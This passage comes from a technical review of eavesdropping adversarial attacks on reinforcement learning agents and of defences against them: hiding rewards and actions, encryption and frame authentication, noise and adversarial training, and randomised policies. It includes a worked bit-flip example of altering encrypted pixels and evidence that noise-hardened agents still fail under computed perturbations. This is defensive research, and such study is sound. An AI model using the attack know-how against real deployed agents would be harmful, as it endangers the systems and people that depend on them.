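D_KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum is over the false states ŝₜ that the budget allows. The factor γᵗ weakens the penalty as an episode goes on. With γ = 0.99, step 100 counts 37% as much as the first step. The researchers justify this weighting by proving that an upper limit on the attacker's gain depends most on how sensitive the victim is in early steps.

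An older defence uses the same penalty without the time factor. Adding the factor improved performance on the victims' original tasks by an average of 28%, but two tasks account for much of this, and half of the ten improvements were about 10% or less. Protection was usually similar. For the attack that aimed to close a window, the best result of six attack methods fell from a reward of 4,505 on an undefended victim to 482 with the time factor and 485 without it. For the attack that aimed to close a drawer, the time factor removed the protection. The best attack earned 4,860 against the new defence, 4,760 against no defence and 4 against the older one. (The older defence also badly hurt the victim's original performance in this case.)

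### The access each attack requires

None of these attackers observes the victim's rewards, so none of the studies tests SR or SRA. The attack on robot controllers uses task rewards, but the attacker gets them by practising in a matching environment. BIA learns from a reward signal it constructs by comparing the victim's behaviour with the demonstrations.

| Attack | Signals recorded | Other access in preparation | Threat model | Task rewards |
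|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalign (Andam and colleagues) | Every agent's states | None | S, for a team | No |
| Hadamard (Andam and colleagues) | None | None | Less than S | No |
| Robot controllers (Fan and colleagues) | States and actions of a safe agent | Matching environment | Outside the four; the recordings alone would be SA | Yes, from practice |
| Traffic signals (Saleh and colleagues) | States of one road, victim's actions | None | SA, with a partial view of the state | No |
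| BIA, no-box (Yamabe and colleagues) | Victim's states | Queries through false states; demonstrations of the target behaviour | Outside the four | No |

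## What protects an agent against an eavesdropping attacker?

A snooping attacker needs recorded signals and a way to alter the agent's input. An operator can try to block either one, or instead train an agent that tolerates altered input or is harder to copy. The table shows what each way of protecting the signals leaves available to an attacker that could otherwise see them all.

| Measure | Proxies the attacker can still train | Can it still deliver perturbations? |
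|---|---|---|
| Hide rewards | Action, next-state | Yes |
| Hide actions | Value, next-state | Yes |
| Hide both | Next-state | Yes |
| Encrypt states | None | Perhaps fixed patterns |
| Reject altered states | All that its signals allow | No |

### Hiding rewards and actions

Inkawhich and colleagues' results suggest hiding an agent's actions before its rewards, although their paper doesn't evaluate concealment as a defence. A trained agent can easily do without rewards, but hiding them leaves the attacker with the action proxy, which performed strongly in every game. Hiding actions leaves only proxies that were usually weaker. This might help little in Breakout, where the next-state proxy did about as well as the action proxy. Hiding either signal also rules out the timing method, which needs both.

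Actions are hard to hide because they have visible effects, and a traffic-light controller can't hide its actions at all. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) uses a grid world without randomness, where the sequence of states captures the sequence of actions. If the agent moves one square to the left, it must have chosen "left". An operator shouldn't rely on the S threat model's assumption that the attacker can't infer actions this way.

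Hiding an agent's signals may also be useless if the attacker can get recordings of another agent. The attack by Fan and colleagues usually worked as well with demonstrations from a different safe policy for the same task.

### Reading frames and altering them

Encrypting the states protects an agent better than hiding the other signals, because every proxy takes a state as its input. An attacker that can't read the states can't train a proxy, and even if it gets one from elsewhere, it can't compute perturbations without the states.

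But encryption alone doesn't always prevent alteration. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with one secret bit, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted message. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, which is 01100100 in binary, and the secret bits are 01011010. The encrypted pixel is 00111110. If the attacker flips the fourth bit from the right, the agent's computer decrypts the result as 01101100, or 108. The attacker has changed the pixel by 8 grey levels, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, without being able to read it.

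Since the attacker can't see the original bit, it doesn't know whether the flip makes the pixel brighter or darker. On an unpredictable picture the result is close to random noise, which a noise-hardened agent may well tolerate. But if the attacker knows that the background is black, it can brighten any background pixels it likes and so draw a fixed pattern. (This works on raw pixels. In compressed video, a flipped bit could corrupt much of the picture.)

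The camera can protect frames against alteration by sending each one with an authentication code computed from the frame and a secret key. The agent's computer recomputes the code and rejects the frame if the codes differ. An attacker without the key can still read unencrypted frames and train a proxy on them, but it can't make the computer accept an altered frame. The code should also cover a frame number, so the attacker can't resend an old frame. The attacker may still be able to block frames, so the operator has to decide what the agent does when frames stop arriving.

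These measures protect only the link. They would not stop malicious software that changes the image after the computer has checked it, which is one of the attack routes Xiao and colleagues suggest. The snooping experiments can't show how much protecting the link helps, because Inkawhich and colleagues let the attacker alter the input in every threat model.

### Training with random noise

If the attacker can alter frames, the agent has to withstand the changes. The Atari agents hardened against random noise did withstand it, but they still failed under the proxy attacks. A linear example shows how both can be true.

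Suppose that changing any one of an agent's 28,224 inputs by some amount changes the gap between the scores of its best and second-best actions by the same amount. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 per input typically changes the gap by only about 2.9, because most of the contributions cancel. An agent trained with this noise can learn to protect itself by keeping the gap at about 12, four times as large. But an attacker that moves every input by 0.03 in the harmful direction changes the gap by 847. To close a gap of 12, it needs the right direction on only 50.7% of the inputs, so even a very poor proxy would be enough. Real networks aren't this simple, and a real proxy would have to be better. Still, training with noise hardly ever shows the agent a frame in which thousands of small changes all push the gap in the same direction.

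Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for image classifiers, and added that noise can even make a training example easier. They tested it on handwritten digits, using one-step attacks at ε = 0.25 computed from each network's own gradient.

| Training | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| With random-sign noise | 86.2% |
| With uniform noise | 90.4% |
| With adversarial examples | 17.9% |

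Training on adversarial examples also helped against transferred attacks. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% when attacked with perturbations computed on the ordinary network.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a related result. When an input lies near a locally flat decision boundary, the chance that random noise pushes it across shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. They also trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes in a set of small colour photographs. Computed perturbations fooled these networks on about 90% of test images. Random perturbations up to five times as large, with 2,000 tried per image, fooled them on only 2.6% of those same images. Training with noise did not make the networks significantly less vulnerable to computed perturbations,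 and it greatly reduced their accuracy. The noise-hardened Atari agents showed no comparable loss of performance.

Sutton and colleagues also show that random noise can be effective if typical inputs lie extremely close to the decision boundary. This may be true of ordinary Atari agents, which fail under faint noise. If so, training with noise would move the boundary far enough away to stop random changes but not computed ones. Nobody appears to have measured these distances for the victims of the snooping attacks.

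Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, put the noise in the network's weights instead. In their NoisyNet agents, each noisy weight is a learned average plus a random number multiplied by a learned scale. They compared these agents with ordinary DQN agents on three Atari games, using one-step attacks that could change each pixel by one grey level. The NoisyNet agents lost less of their score in all three games, whether the attacker had the victim's network or used a replica.

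Behzadan and Munir suggest that random weights make attacks transfer less well. In a linear model, however, weight noise cancels out just as input noise does. If the weights are μ plus zero-mean noise, a perturbation δ changes the output by μ·δ on average, so a direction that works on the average weights still works. The benefit may instead come from training, because weight noise also replaced the random actions that DQN normally uses to explore. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also used only two agents of each kind per game and a much smaller budget than the snooping attacks.

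### Choosing at random among good actions

An operator can also make the recordings harder to learn from. Behzadan and Hsu, whose copies of CartPole agents produced transferable attacks, proposed that the victim choose at random among actions of nearly equal value. They call this constrained randomization of policy (CRoP). The operator sets a tolerance, and the agent is supposed to exclude any action whose value falls below the best action's by more than that.

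Suppose three actions have the values Q = (5.0, 4.8, 2.0) and the tolerance is 0.5. The second action is worse than the best by 0.2 and the third by 3.0, so the agent should choose between the first and the second. If it picks each half the time, it loses 0.1 on average. But the algorithm as printed admits an action a′ if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≥ Ω_max,

where a is the best action and Ω_max is the tolerance. This inequality points the wrong way. It admits the third action and excludes the second, while the algorithm always keeps the first, so the average loss rises to 1.5. Behzadan and Hsu presented CRoP as a concept and did no experiment with it.

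Piazza and Behzadan (2021) corrected the inequality and tested the idea in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*. Their agent takes the best action with probability δ. Otherwise, it picks at random among the other actions that are worse by less than ρ. If there are none, it takes the best action. With δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the agent in the example takes the first action 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. It loses 0.06 per decision on average, below the general limit of (1 − δ)ρ = 0.15. The limit holds only if the agent's value estimates are accurate.

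In Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders, copies trained on randomised play generally scored lower early in training than copies trained on normal play. But a snooping attacker can use a proxy that plays badly if its gradients are useful, and Piazza and Behzadan did not test whether perturbations computed on the copies still worked on the victim.

CRoP could even help such an attacker. With δ = 0.7, an action proxy trained on enough data still ranks the first action highest, so the attack uses the right label. The attacker can also learn from the recording that the second action is nearly as good. Because the victim randomises only where the alternatives lose little reward, a state where the action proxy gives one action almost all the probability is probably one where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. An SA attacker could use this to time its attacks.

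A lower δ might mislead the attacker. With δ = 0, the victim in the example always takes the second action, and an attack that pushes it away from that action may push it towards the best one. But heavy randomisation can make the victim play worse. In Piazza and Behzadan's Breakout tests, ten games lasted 51,686 steps in total with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, but only 8,450 with δ = 0 and ρ = 0.1, which suggests that the agent lost its lives much sooner with the second pair of settings.

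Zhan and colleagues randomise once per episode instead. They train a group of policies together and pick one at random to play each episode. Training maximises

(average return of the group) − β·(return of a clone),

where β sets how much importance the operator gives to harming the clone. The clone learns from recordings that don't identify which policy was playing. If one policy goes round an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a clone that mixes them at every step may go back and forth.

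On a 10 by 10 grid where each step loses one point, the group of policies had an average return of −16.24, while its clone averaged −44.27 despite having a million recorded steps to learn from. A group trained in the ordinary way to about the same level (−16.74) gave no protection, and its clone scored −16.67. The defence substantially lowers the agent's own return, since the best possible policy averages −9. It also largely failed in preliminary tests against an observer with memory, which can work out from recent steps which policy is in use. These tests, too, measured how well the clone plays, not whether attacks transfer from it.

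An operator that publishes recordings can corrupt them without changing the agent. Fan and colleagues added noise to the observations or actions, or included episodes of random play, and then retrained the attacker's models. In DroneCircle, the corruption weakened the attack in 14 of 15 cases but made the recordings much less useful for legitimate imitation. In DroneRun, it made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as damaging at small and medium budgets. Corrupting published data does not protect against a live eavesdropper, which records the uncorrupted signals that the agent uses.

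### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes the agent to computed perturbations while it learns. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of an adversarially trained reinforcement learning agent against an attacker that has only recordings. The closest is the study by Fan and colleagues, whose attacker learns from recordings but also trains in a matching environment. Because this attacker has more access than a snooping one, a defence that stops it might also stop a snooping attacker, and a defence that fails against it could still work against snooping.

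The table shows the average number of safety violations per episode at ε = 0.10. The max-reward and max-cost attacks used in training follow the victim's estimates of future reward and cost. The KL penalty has three versions, kl, klmc and klmr, and is similar to the one that Yamabe and colleagues extended.

| Victim's training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
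| Uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Max-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Max-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| KL penalty, kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| KL penalty, klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty, klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

Training on the max-reward or max-cost attack cut violations by about a third in CarCircle but increased them in DroneRun. Like the noise-trained agent, the attack-trained agents in CarCircle resisted random noise much better than the ordinary agent did, so testing them only with noise would have made them look much safer than they were.

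The KL penalty reduced violations in every case that Fan and colleagues report, probably because it makes the victim less sensitive to small changes in general, while the other methods train it on particular changes. The attacker's models fitted the hardened victims' recordings about as well as the ordinary victim's, so the protection doesn't seem to come from making the victim harder to learn from. Even when the attack used the victim's own gradients, it caused only 7.5 violations in the klmc agent in CarCircle.

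The penalty can also make the agent worse at its task. In DroneRun, the normal return fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded the klmr agent because its return was close to zero even without an attack. Each figure comes from only one trained agent, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

A cautious agent may be safer even if its actions are easy to change. In CarRun, Fan and colleagues also attacked cars trained with FOCOPS, another safe reinforcement learning method. These cars drove more slowly and earned returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the ordinary car. At budgets up to ε = 0.10, they broke no safety rules, even when the attacker used the cars' own gradients. At ε = 0.20, they committed 29 to 68 violations per episode, compared with 257 for the ordinary car, probably because a slower car has more room for error before it breaks the speed limit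 or leaves its corridor.
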